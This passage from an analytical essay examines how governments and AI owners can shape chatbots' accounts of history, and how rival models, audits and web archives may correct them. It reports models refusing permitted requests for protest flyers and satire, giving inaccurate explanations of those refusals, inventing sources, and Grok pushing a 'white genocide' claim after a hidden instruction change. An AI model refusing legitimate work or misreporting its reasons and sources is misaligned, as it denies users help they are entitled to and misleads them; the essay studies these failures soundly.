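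The purchasing rules apply only to models that agencies buy, and a vendor could supply the government with a separate version. The rules would affect the public if a developer found it cheaper to sell everyone the same modified model. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy that could affect public chatbots directly. According to the law firm BCLP, the FTC warns in its draft that a developer could secretly train a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices in the facts". BCLP notes that most of the draft's examples are hypothetical. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the policy would restrain speech in advance based on viewpoint. The FTC took comments until 31 July 2026.

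### Foreign products built on Chinese models

A company in Tokyo doesn't have to follow China's rules for chatbots, but it may build its product on a model designed to comply with them. Japanese companies have often chosen Alibaba's Qwen because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. By the end of July 2025, six Japanese companies had together released 19 models derived from Chinese ones. Some of these are registered as "domestic base models" in projects organised by Japan's economy ministry and a national research institution, so customers might not suspect that they have Chinese origins.

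Ito and Takaguchi tested four Japanese models derived from Qwen, 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models to find out what such derived models inherit. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese, from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University built to test compliance with China's safety requirements. They counted replies that contained a refusal such as "I cannot answer" or a disclaimer such as "As an AI language model".

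| Models | Replies with a refusal or disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Chinese (17 models) | 40.7% |
| Japanese, derived from Qwen (4 models) | 11.7% |
| Llama (4 models) | 5.8% |

The Japanese models varied widely around their average. Two scored zero, one scored 11% and one 35.7%. When asked how to support separatist activity in Taiwan, one of the two that scored above zero replied that Taiwan was an inseparable part of China. The other called the Uyghur independence movement illegal, violent and destructive. Ito and Takaguchi also read the answers of the two models that scored zero and confirmed that much of the Chinese political character was gone, but they could not establish why. The developers had further pretrained all four models on Japanese text, so that alone doesn't explain the difference.

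The percentages are a rough guide to Chinese influence. One Chinese model, Baichuan 7B, scored zero, while one version of Llama scored 21.3%. Counting set phrases also misses fluent answers that repeat Beijing's position. Many of the questions are requests for help with wrongdoing, such as distorting historical facts to attack the Party's image, and a cautious model from any country might refuse those.

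The question set leaves out the Tiananmen crackdown and the names of Chinese leaders, so the test provides little evidence about how models describe particular events. Japanese users would also normally ask in Japanese, which might change the answers. The sample replies do show that Chinese positions on territory can survive retraining by a foreign company that had no obligation to keep them. The Chinese state doesn't have to do anything beyond regulating the original developer for this to happen. But it has no control over the retraining, and two of the models lost most of these positions.

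### The Russian and Belarusian plan

Some governments want their own model because they distrust foreign ones. When Sergey Glazyev announced the joint Russian and Belarusian chatbot in July 2025, he said it would be based on "traditional values". The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* (2025) quotes him as saying that it should provide "objective information". Romanenko's *Russia and Belarus plan to create AI model based on "traditional values"* (2025), citing a Belarusian state news agency, reports his complaint that young Belarusians mostly use American or Chinese tools. A shared model could let Belarus, which has far fewer resources than Russia, influence what its citizens read without paying for the whole system.

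Belarus and Russia do not seem to have got far with the plan. Uladzimir Karanik, who chairs the presidium of Belarus's National Academy of Sciences, would say only that he did not rule out a joint language model, according to Reform.news' *Karanik Does Not Rule Out Joint AI Model With Russia*. He said that scientists in the two countries exchange results but are not trying to compete with well-known models. They are using open-source language models to develop tools for tasks such as engineering.

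A Russian AI law that President Putin signed on 26 July 2026 creates two official categories for large models, "sovereign" and "national", according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A Russian developer must control a sovereign model throughout its life, while a national model may include foreign components under open licences. Models in both categories must pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and traditional Russian values.

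The values include patriotism and "historical memory", according to *Sovereign Intelligence* by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, a Ukrainian advocacy group. The center adds that the government can require banks and state information systems to use only sovereign models. That would give developers a commercial reason to pass the check, much as American agencies' contracts do. The law sets a condition that developers still have to train their models to meet, so the center overstates when it claims that the law in effect programs AI to reject or distort information that contradicts state policy. Russian officials, including the former president Dmitry Medvedev, have already complained that the country's chatbots are not patriotic enough.

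A developer that started from a foreign open-weight model such as Qwen would have further difficulties. Qwen learned about Russian history from text written in many countries, and that knowledge would remain in the weights unless the developer managed to suppress it. The model might also repeat Beijing's positions on China, so a state that used it to defend its own account of the past could end up spreading Beijing's account as well.

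### Caution about criticising governments

A developer may also restrict its model to avoid offending a government or endangering users. The state then benefits without demanding anything. In July 2026, the Oversight Board published the best evidence of a pattern that such caution could produce.

In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies. It asked them in English to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders, offices, institutions and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board repeated each request five times and switched off the hosting companies' content filters, so the refusals came from the models.

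On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board classed some replies as refusals even though the model had written something, such as a poem that praised its target or contained no criticism. The results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Refusals, restrictive places | Refusals, permissive places |
|---|---|---|
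| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

(The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about two-thirds of requests about restrictive places and a little under half of the rest.)

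Neither the developer nor the country of origin explains how often the models refused. One Google model never refused, while another refused 30% of requests about restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more often than both Chinese models.

The Board says it cannot determine whether the cause is bias in the training text, caution from later training, deliberate restrictions by developers, or some combination of these. Some details point to caution. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get somebody arrested. When asked for a flyer about the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which prohibit insulting the monarch.

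A model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, and in one reply wrote that it could not criticise "any other political leader" either. But it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Local law also makes it hard to explain the refusal rate for Taiwan, which protects free speech but had the fifth-highest rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Perhaps the models treat anything connected with China's claims as sensitive, but the Board did not test this.

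The Board describes the results as restrictions reaching users abroad, because it sent its requests from Australia. That describes the effect fairly, since an Australian who wanted to protest against the Saudi government might get no help. However, the Board said in its request for a flyer that the protest was in the country concerned, and the models had no obvious way of knowing where the user was. A model could reasonably have warned that handing out such a flyer in Bangkok was dangerous, but it could have done so and still written the flyer.

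The study tested present-day criticism, and none of its requests asked what had happened in the past. A model that won't write a flyer may still give an accurate account of the same government's record. When Claude Opus 4.1 refused a flyer about the Chinese government, it offered to discuss governance "in an educational context instead". The Board also asked for opinions, including whether a leader had done a good job, which is closer to a historical judgement. Models refused these requests 41% of the time for both groups, so the gap in refusals disappeared. The 34% therefore can't be used to estimate how often these models would withhold an account of June 1989.

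The study is still better evidence of a problem than the FTC's mostly hypothetical examples, a contrast Calvert (2026) draws in *Chilling Political Dissent*. If caution causes some of the refusals, the governments that punish their critics most severely may benefit most, because developers have the strongest reason to worry about users in those countries. Such a government would benefit without spending anything on the model or making a request that someone could discover.

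### Owners' power and Grokipedia

A model's owners can change its accounts of the past without any state's involvement. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said that the company would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result. That October, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk considered Wikipedia politically biased and promoted Grokipedia as an alternative. Volunteers write and edit Wikipedia, whereas xAI controls the model that writes Grokipedia and the instructions it follows.

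A few people inside an AI company can greatly affect what its model tells users. In May 2025 Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Whatever the motive, this was a failure of control within the company, and there is no sign that a government was involved.

A state can direct how a model's owner uses its power if the owner needs something from the state and would rather comply than go without it. Suppose a government tells xAI that it will renew a contract only if Grokipedia's article on a past war leaves out a massacre. xAI might refuse if the contract is worth little. For example, xAI charges US agencies $0.42 each for 18 months of Grok, according to Hickok, although access to government users may be worth far more than the fee. A threat to prosecute the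 owner or shut it out of a large market would be harder to resist.

The law also affects how far a state can go. In the United States, a model's owner can challenge a government demand in court, and EFF argues that the Constitution protects both a developer's choices about its model and the resulting answers. In China, a developer that defied the regulator could have its service shut down.

The American government seems to have tolerated Grok's answers about the Holocaust rather than directed xAI to produce them. It kept buying Grok despite those answers, and Hickok does not report that it asked for them or for any other account of the past. A demand or threat followed by a changed answer would be evidence of direction. But a government that already agreed with a model's owner about the past would not need to demand anything, so investigators might find no evidence connecting the state to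 the altered account.

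## Whether other models, audits and archives correct an altered account

Readers can discover that an account of the past is wrong without knowing who altered it, but they need a better account to compare it with. That account might come from another chatbot, a researcher's tests or a saved copy of a document. The argument's fourth premise is that such sources do not correct the altered account.

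### The case that models protect the record

Companies in several countries build chatbots, while a country's schoolbooks may all come from one ministry. Beijing cannot tell OpenAI or the French company Mistral how to describe the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989. Someone who asks two chatbots can find differences between their accounts in a minute, whereas a reader in the 1950s would have needed a foreign library.

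However, competition between models helps only people who can use the competing models, and China blocks ChatGPT. The hundreds of services that have filed with China's regulator are subject to the same rules, so a reader who compares several of them may get the approved account from each.

Downloaded weights are a stronger protection, because a state cannot recall them once people in many countries have copies, just as the Soviet publisher could not make a London library cut out the Beria pages. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Someone in a closed country could run it offline, without an operator's filters or a log of the questions.

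But the file also preserves whatever its developer trained into it. Someone has to retrain the model to restore suppressed answers, and other people then have to hear of the new version and own a computer that can run it. A government can also punish anyone it catches sharing copies.

The most persuasive argument in favour of models is that they can reach people who would never visit an archive. A chatbot can explain the Chinese legal debates of 1956 to a fifteen-year-old in Vietnamese, at whatever level of detail she wants. Hardly anyone read the journals that carried those debates, so even a moderately accurate answer could bring the documented account to many more people than the journals did.

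Most people, though, probably use whichever chatbot comes with their phone, search engine or school account. If it gives an altered answer, they may see no reason to switch to a better chatbot, because the altered answer is just as easy to read. Few of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment used free access to foreign news until someone paid them to try it.

### Whether rival models make independent mistakes

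Even readers who compare chatbots learn little if the chatbots make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average. Random choice would have produced a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

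Some of this agreement may not come from similarity between the models, since even unrelated models will pick the same wrong option if it seems much more plausible than the others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about how alike models are can change drastically depending on how we assume independent models would behave.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training text as one possible cause. But an event that surprised everyone would also push all three forecasts wrong in the same direction, even if the models had no training text in common.

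Two language models may give the same wrong answer because it is a tempting one. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair in a group of 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often the two would share a wrong answer by chance. Pairs still tended to share more wrong answers than estimated.

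Researchers also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would share the fewest mistakes. They compressed the models' replies to open-ended questions, separately and in pairs, because texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most patterns in common scored 0.167 for shared mistakes and those with the fewest scored 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of the replies made almost no difference to how many mistakes the models shared. A reader therefore can't get an independent second opinion just by choosing a chatbot that seems to make different points.

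None of these studies tested altered history. Their results matter most for alterations that come through training text, because rival companies collect much of the same text from the web. A rival's chatbot is a much better check when one company has fine-tuned its model to give a false account or added a hidden instruction before the user's question.

### Three chatbots on Nordic history

In *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) compared how the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat answered questions about the contested history of the Nordic countries. Between August 2025 and January 2026, they asked the chatbots in Finnish, Swedish and English about colonialism, NATO, and the record of the oil and forest industries.

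The clearest difference was over NATO. When asked how the alliance affected the region's Indigenous peoples, DeepSeek gave a stock reply that NATO's expansion was an American move to "contain and suppress" other nations. At other times it described the Nordic countries' membership as a "pragmatic adaptation" to new threats, so someone who asked only once could have received either view. Some of DeepSeek's replies on NATO were in Chinese.

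On colonialism, DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, was more informative than the two Western ones. All three covered the Nordic states' treatment of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and part of Russia, but only DeepSeek mentioned groups that had resisted. ChatGPT described the Nordic countries' colonial influence as "relatively limited" compared with that of other European powers.

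The three chatbots also left out many of the same things. Asked about the responsibility of the Finnish forest industry or Norwegian oil, they mostly repeated the industries' own story of steady progress and said almost nothing about past damage. They hardly mentioned Indigenous views on NATO or oil unless asked about them. This could have happened without anyone arranging it, because ministries and companies publish plenty of text, and the word "responsibility" probably steered the chatbots towards company websites. A reader who compared the answers would have noticed DeepSeek's slogan about NATO but not these shared omissions.

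The chatbots rarely mentioned the past unless asked about it. This weakens the hope that chatbots will teach people censored history they weren't looking for.

Pelevina and Mervaala read the answers closely but did not count them or score them against a fixed standard, so their study is good evidence of how chatbots differ but not of how often.

### One permitted model, five rivals, or visible sources

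Suppose soldiers killed 200 villagers in 1952 and the state denies it. A survivor's memoir and a few foreign newspapers record what happened.

If a state permits only one language model and controls its operator, everyone who asks the model about an event the state denies gets the denial. A memoir describing the event may still exist, but readers won't look for it unless they doubt the model's answer.

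If five rival models each have a 30% chance of giving the denial, and those chances are independent, the probability that all five give it is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. A reader who asked all five would almost certainly learn that the killing is at least in dispute.

All five models are much more likely to give the denial together if they learned from the same text. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this text is so one-sided that every model gives the denial, and that otherwise each model independently has a 12.5% chance of giving it. Each model still gives the denial 30% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But all five give it just over 20% of the time, about 80 times as often as before.

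A reader who asks only one of the five models gets the denial 30% of the time in either case. The other models help that reader only indirectly, for example if a journalist notices the disagreement and the company corrects its model.

A law could instead require a model to show its sources. If the only source for the model's denial of the killing is the state's newspaper, a careful reader can see how narrow the evidence is. Few readers will check the sources, judging by how rarely people click on the links in Google's summaries. But one historian who does can tell everyone else, if it is safe.

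Such a law would leave gaps. A list of sources would not show that the model had left out a memoir. A cited document may itself be a cut version, like the online editions of the Chinese law journals. The model may also invent the sources it lists. Pelevina and Mervaala found that DeepSeek frequently made up sources when it was not searching the web, and that all three chatbots sometimes attributed their answers to "general knowledge". The law would have to require links to passages that the program had retrieved.

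Five competing models that all showed their sources would be the hardest to corrupt, because the state would have to alter the documents as well as the models' answers. But a government that controls its country's market for models has no reason to allow that arrangement.

### How an audit detects an altered answer

A chatbot's answer has no original version to check it against, so an auditor compares it with other answers. The basic method is to ask the same question many times while changing one thing.

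| What the auditor changes | What a difference may reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Slanted training text, or fine-tuning in one language | A translation that changes the question |
| Model | One company's policy, or one country's rules | A weaker model that knows less |
| Date | A new version, instruction or filter | Different web search results, or chance |
| Tester's location | A filter for users in one country | A test version that only some users receive |

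Translating a question can change how a model interprets it. When Pelevina and Mervaala asked in Finnish about "climate obstructionism", meaning efforts to delay action on climate change, ChatGPT and DeepSeek interpreted the term as obstructing climate change itself. The researchers had to add the English term in brackets.

Noels and colleagues cite a finding that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when asked in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. A question can be worded almost identically in both scripts, so a difference in the answers probably comes from the text or training associated with each script.

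An auditor can also test why a model refused a request. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes removing the political content from the request and asking again. If the model then answers, the political content probably caused the refusal, rather than a general concern for safety.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning that some models display before they answer with their final answers. A fact that appears in DeepSeek's reasoning but not in its final answer was available to the model. But a fact's absence from the reasoning doesn't prove that the model lacked the information, because the displayed reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

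A language model picks its words partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence. Pan and Xu repeated each question 100 times and shuffled the order so that no question always followed the same one. They also reran the test at different randomness settings.

Suppose an auditor asks one question 100 times and gets 36 refusals. The observed rate, *p*, is 0.36, and its standard error, a measure of how much the rate would vary by chance, is

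√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.36 × 0.64 / 100) = 0.048

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side, which is 0.094. The model's true refusal rate is therefore likely to be somewhere between roughly 27% and 45%. (More exactly, about 95% of intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate.)

If the same test gives 28 refusals a month later, a fall of eight percentage points, the company may not have changed anything, because the margin of error for the difference between two such tests is about 13 points. With 1,000 repeats each month, the margin would be about four points, and the same fall would be good evidence of a change. Even if an auditor gets no refusals in 100 attempts, the true refusal rate could be as high as 3%.

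Repeating questions doesn't make up for asking too few. Pan and Xu's design gives 14,500 replies per model, for which the formula would put the margin of error below one point. But if a model always refuses some questions and always answers the rest, the repeats add no information. The margin is then about eight points for the wider range of subjects that the 145 questions are meant to represent. That figure also assumes the questions are a random sample, whereas Pan and Xu deliberately chose many that the authorities were known to censor.

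### Why omissions are harder to count

Refusals are fairly easy to count because they are short and use familiar phrases. To count omissions, an auditor first has to decide what a full answer would contain.

Noels and colleagues had Google's Gemini check the models' descriptions of politicians against a list of widely accepted norms, such as human rights and the prohibition of war crimes, and record whether each description mentioned harm or help to them. If a large enough share of the descriptions mentioned something, they counted its absence from any other description as an omission.

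Suppose 14 models each give one answer and the threshold is 80%. If 12 answers mention that a general ordered a massacre, the method flags the other two for omitting it. If only 11 mention it, the share is 79%, and the method does not flag the three that leave it out. If all 14 leave it out, the method flags none of them. It would also have missed what all three chatbots in the Nordic study left out.

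Historians could write the list of expected facts instead, which would avoid relying on the models' consensus. But writing lists for thousands of politicians would take a great deal of work, and historians may disagree about which facts are essential. Short answers also omit more facts of every kind, so the auditor has to check whether the missing facts have something in common.

AI models used to judge other models make errors of their own. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when researchers treat one model's answers as correct and mark other models against them. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It especially overrated models from its own company, and it underrated models more accurate than itself. A judge that had learned a sanitised account of a massacre would likewise tend to mark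 sanitised answers as correct. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known correct answers, separately for every model it marks.

Audits of online services also go out of date. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between two models depending on the question, so a tester could get answers from both without noticing. Pelevina and Mervaala warn that later researchers may not be able to repeat tests of such services.

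Test results can also depend on how and where the tester reaches the model. Noels and colleagues had tested Gemini with most of its safety filters switched off, an option only developers have, so they asked all the questions again with the normal filters on. Location is harder to deal with, because a test from California may not show what someone in Shanghai would see, and asking a volunteer in Shanghai to put the questions could get that person into trouble.

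### What web archives save

An archive can correct a model's answer in a way that another model can't, because it holds the evidence itself. But much of the recent record is online, where pages often disappear. The Pew Research Center (2024) found that 38% of webpages from 2013 were unavailable a decade later. Much of this loss is probably due to neglect, since owners close sites or stop paying for them.

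The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, saves web pages in a public collection called the Wayback Machine. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports how many of the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's data it had saved:

| Page | Share of addresses |
|---|---|
| Still online, with a saved copy | 56% |
| Still online, with no saved copy | 18% |
| Gone, with a saved copy | 16% |
| Gone, with no saved copy | about 10% |

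The library therefore has copies of roughly three in five of the pages that have disappeared. This is probably better than its record for the web as a whole, because much of Pew's sample came from Common Crawl, and the library has added recent Common Crawl pages to its collection. It had saved only about 38% of the general pages from 2013 that had disappeared. The library also did not check whether each page showed the right content.

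A state that deleted any of the unsaved 18% would leave no copy in the Wayback Machine, though a smaller archive might have one.

Dated copies can show that a page existed and roughly when it changed, but not why. The pattern of losses can help explain that. *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) cites Brussee's research on Chinese policy documents, which found that only about 80% of links still worked after two years and that availability varied by whether a policy concerned citizens' daily lives or national security. Random neglect would not easily explain that variation. Messingschlager advises scholars to save what they can, record when they obtained it and treat each disappearance as data, but not to infer a motive too quickly.

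Some rescue projects save material because they expect censors to remove it. *Future Memory* (Wagner, 2020) describes the Digital Archive of Chinese Studies, which preserves public controversies and voices that the Chinese authorities have silenced. Like the court judgments that Liebman and colleagues copied, the archive contains only what somebody saved in time. It is also a selection, so it can show that people expressed an opinion but not how common that opinion was.

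In the United States, people who save deleted government data can work openly, and people outside the government have already taken over the federal database of billion-dollar disasters. But a saved page can be used to correct a chatbot's answer only if someone finds it. A chatbot that searches the live web won't retrieve a deleted page unless it also searches an archive.

### Publishers that block archives

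AI has given news publishers a reason to block web archives. The New York Times told the journalism site Nieman Lab that it blocks the Internet Archive's crawler because the Wayback Machine gives AI companies access to its articles without permission (Engadget, *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*). In April, Fortune (2026) cited a count of 241 sites that refused the crawler, 23 of them belonging to news organisations. A month later, Nieman Lab found more than 340 American local news sites that limited the archive's access, many of them owned by five of the country's seven largest local newspaper publishers (Techdirt, *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, 2026).

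The Internet Archive calls the publishers' fears unfounded. It quotes a Nieman Lab reporter who said that no publisher could point to direct evidence of an AI company taking its articles through the Wayback Machine. Publishers could lack such evidence even if it had happened, because they can't see who downloads copies from the Archive's servers. The Archive says it limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for automated copying.

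The loss to the historical record is more certain. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news, relies on the Wayback Machine for articles from newspapers that have closed. A senior researcher at The New York Times told the Wayback Machine's director that the paper's staff had found material there that was missing from their own archives. A publisher that holds the only copy of an article can also revise it with little risk that anyone will notice.

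These blocks could later help a government, though none asked for them, because persuading a publisher to remove an old article is more effective when no outside copy exists. The Internet Archive is trying to limit the damage by training newsrooms to preserve their own work. Techdirt reports that 33 outlets joined the first group and that the programme aims to reach 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027. The training protects against neglect more than against government pressure, because publishers may still control the copies.

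### Proving that a copy has not changed

An archive can alter its own copies. English Wikipedia had linked almost 700,000 times to archive.today, a site unconnected with the Internet Archive. In February 2026, Wikipedia's editors found that the site's operator, who was in a dispute with a blogger, had replaced one of the operator's own aliases with the blogger's name in some saved pages. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that the editors decided to remove the links. Some had objected that many sources survived only on archive.today.

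A digital fingerprint makes tampering with an archived file easy to detect. A program computes the fingerprint from the file's contents, using a fixed calculation such as SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If a library records a page's fingerprint in 2026 and gets the same one in 2036, the file has not changed. The recorded fingerprint has to be kept somewhere the archive's operator can't edit, or the operator could replace both the file and the fingerprint.

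A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date. An independent service receives the file's fingerprint, attaches the time and signs both with a secret key, so anyone can check the date later. Neither the fingerprint nor the timestamp shows that the contents were true or complete. A ministry could fingerprint and timestamp a censored edition, and the proof would be valid for that edition. A fingerprint also can't restore a lost file.

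Two honest archives may also record different fingerprints for the same article, because their saved pages can include different adverts and menus. Researchers then have to extract and compare the article's text. Newer standards attach to each file a record of its origin and edits, but Messingschlager notes that these standards depend on wide adoption and on trustworthy people vouching for the record.

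A library can also preserve an open-weight model by keeping its file with a dated fingerprint. Ten years later, a researcher can ask the model about June 1989 and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has retrained it. The answer may still differ from what the public saw if the operator of the public version had added a hidden instruction, a filter or web search.

Outsiders can't keep a copy of a closed model such as the one behind ChatGPT, so they can save only its answers. A single answer is a poor record because the model might answer the same question differently the next time. A set of 100 answers to the same question, saved with its exact wording and the language, date, place and model version, would let a later auditor test whether the answers had changed. Someone has to collect that set before the company withdraws the version.
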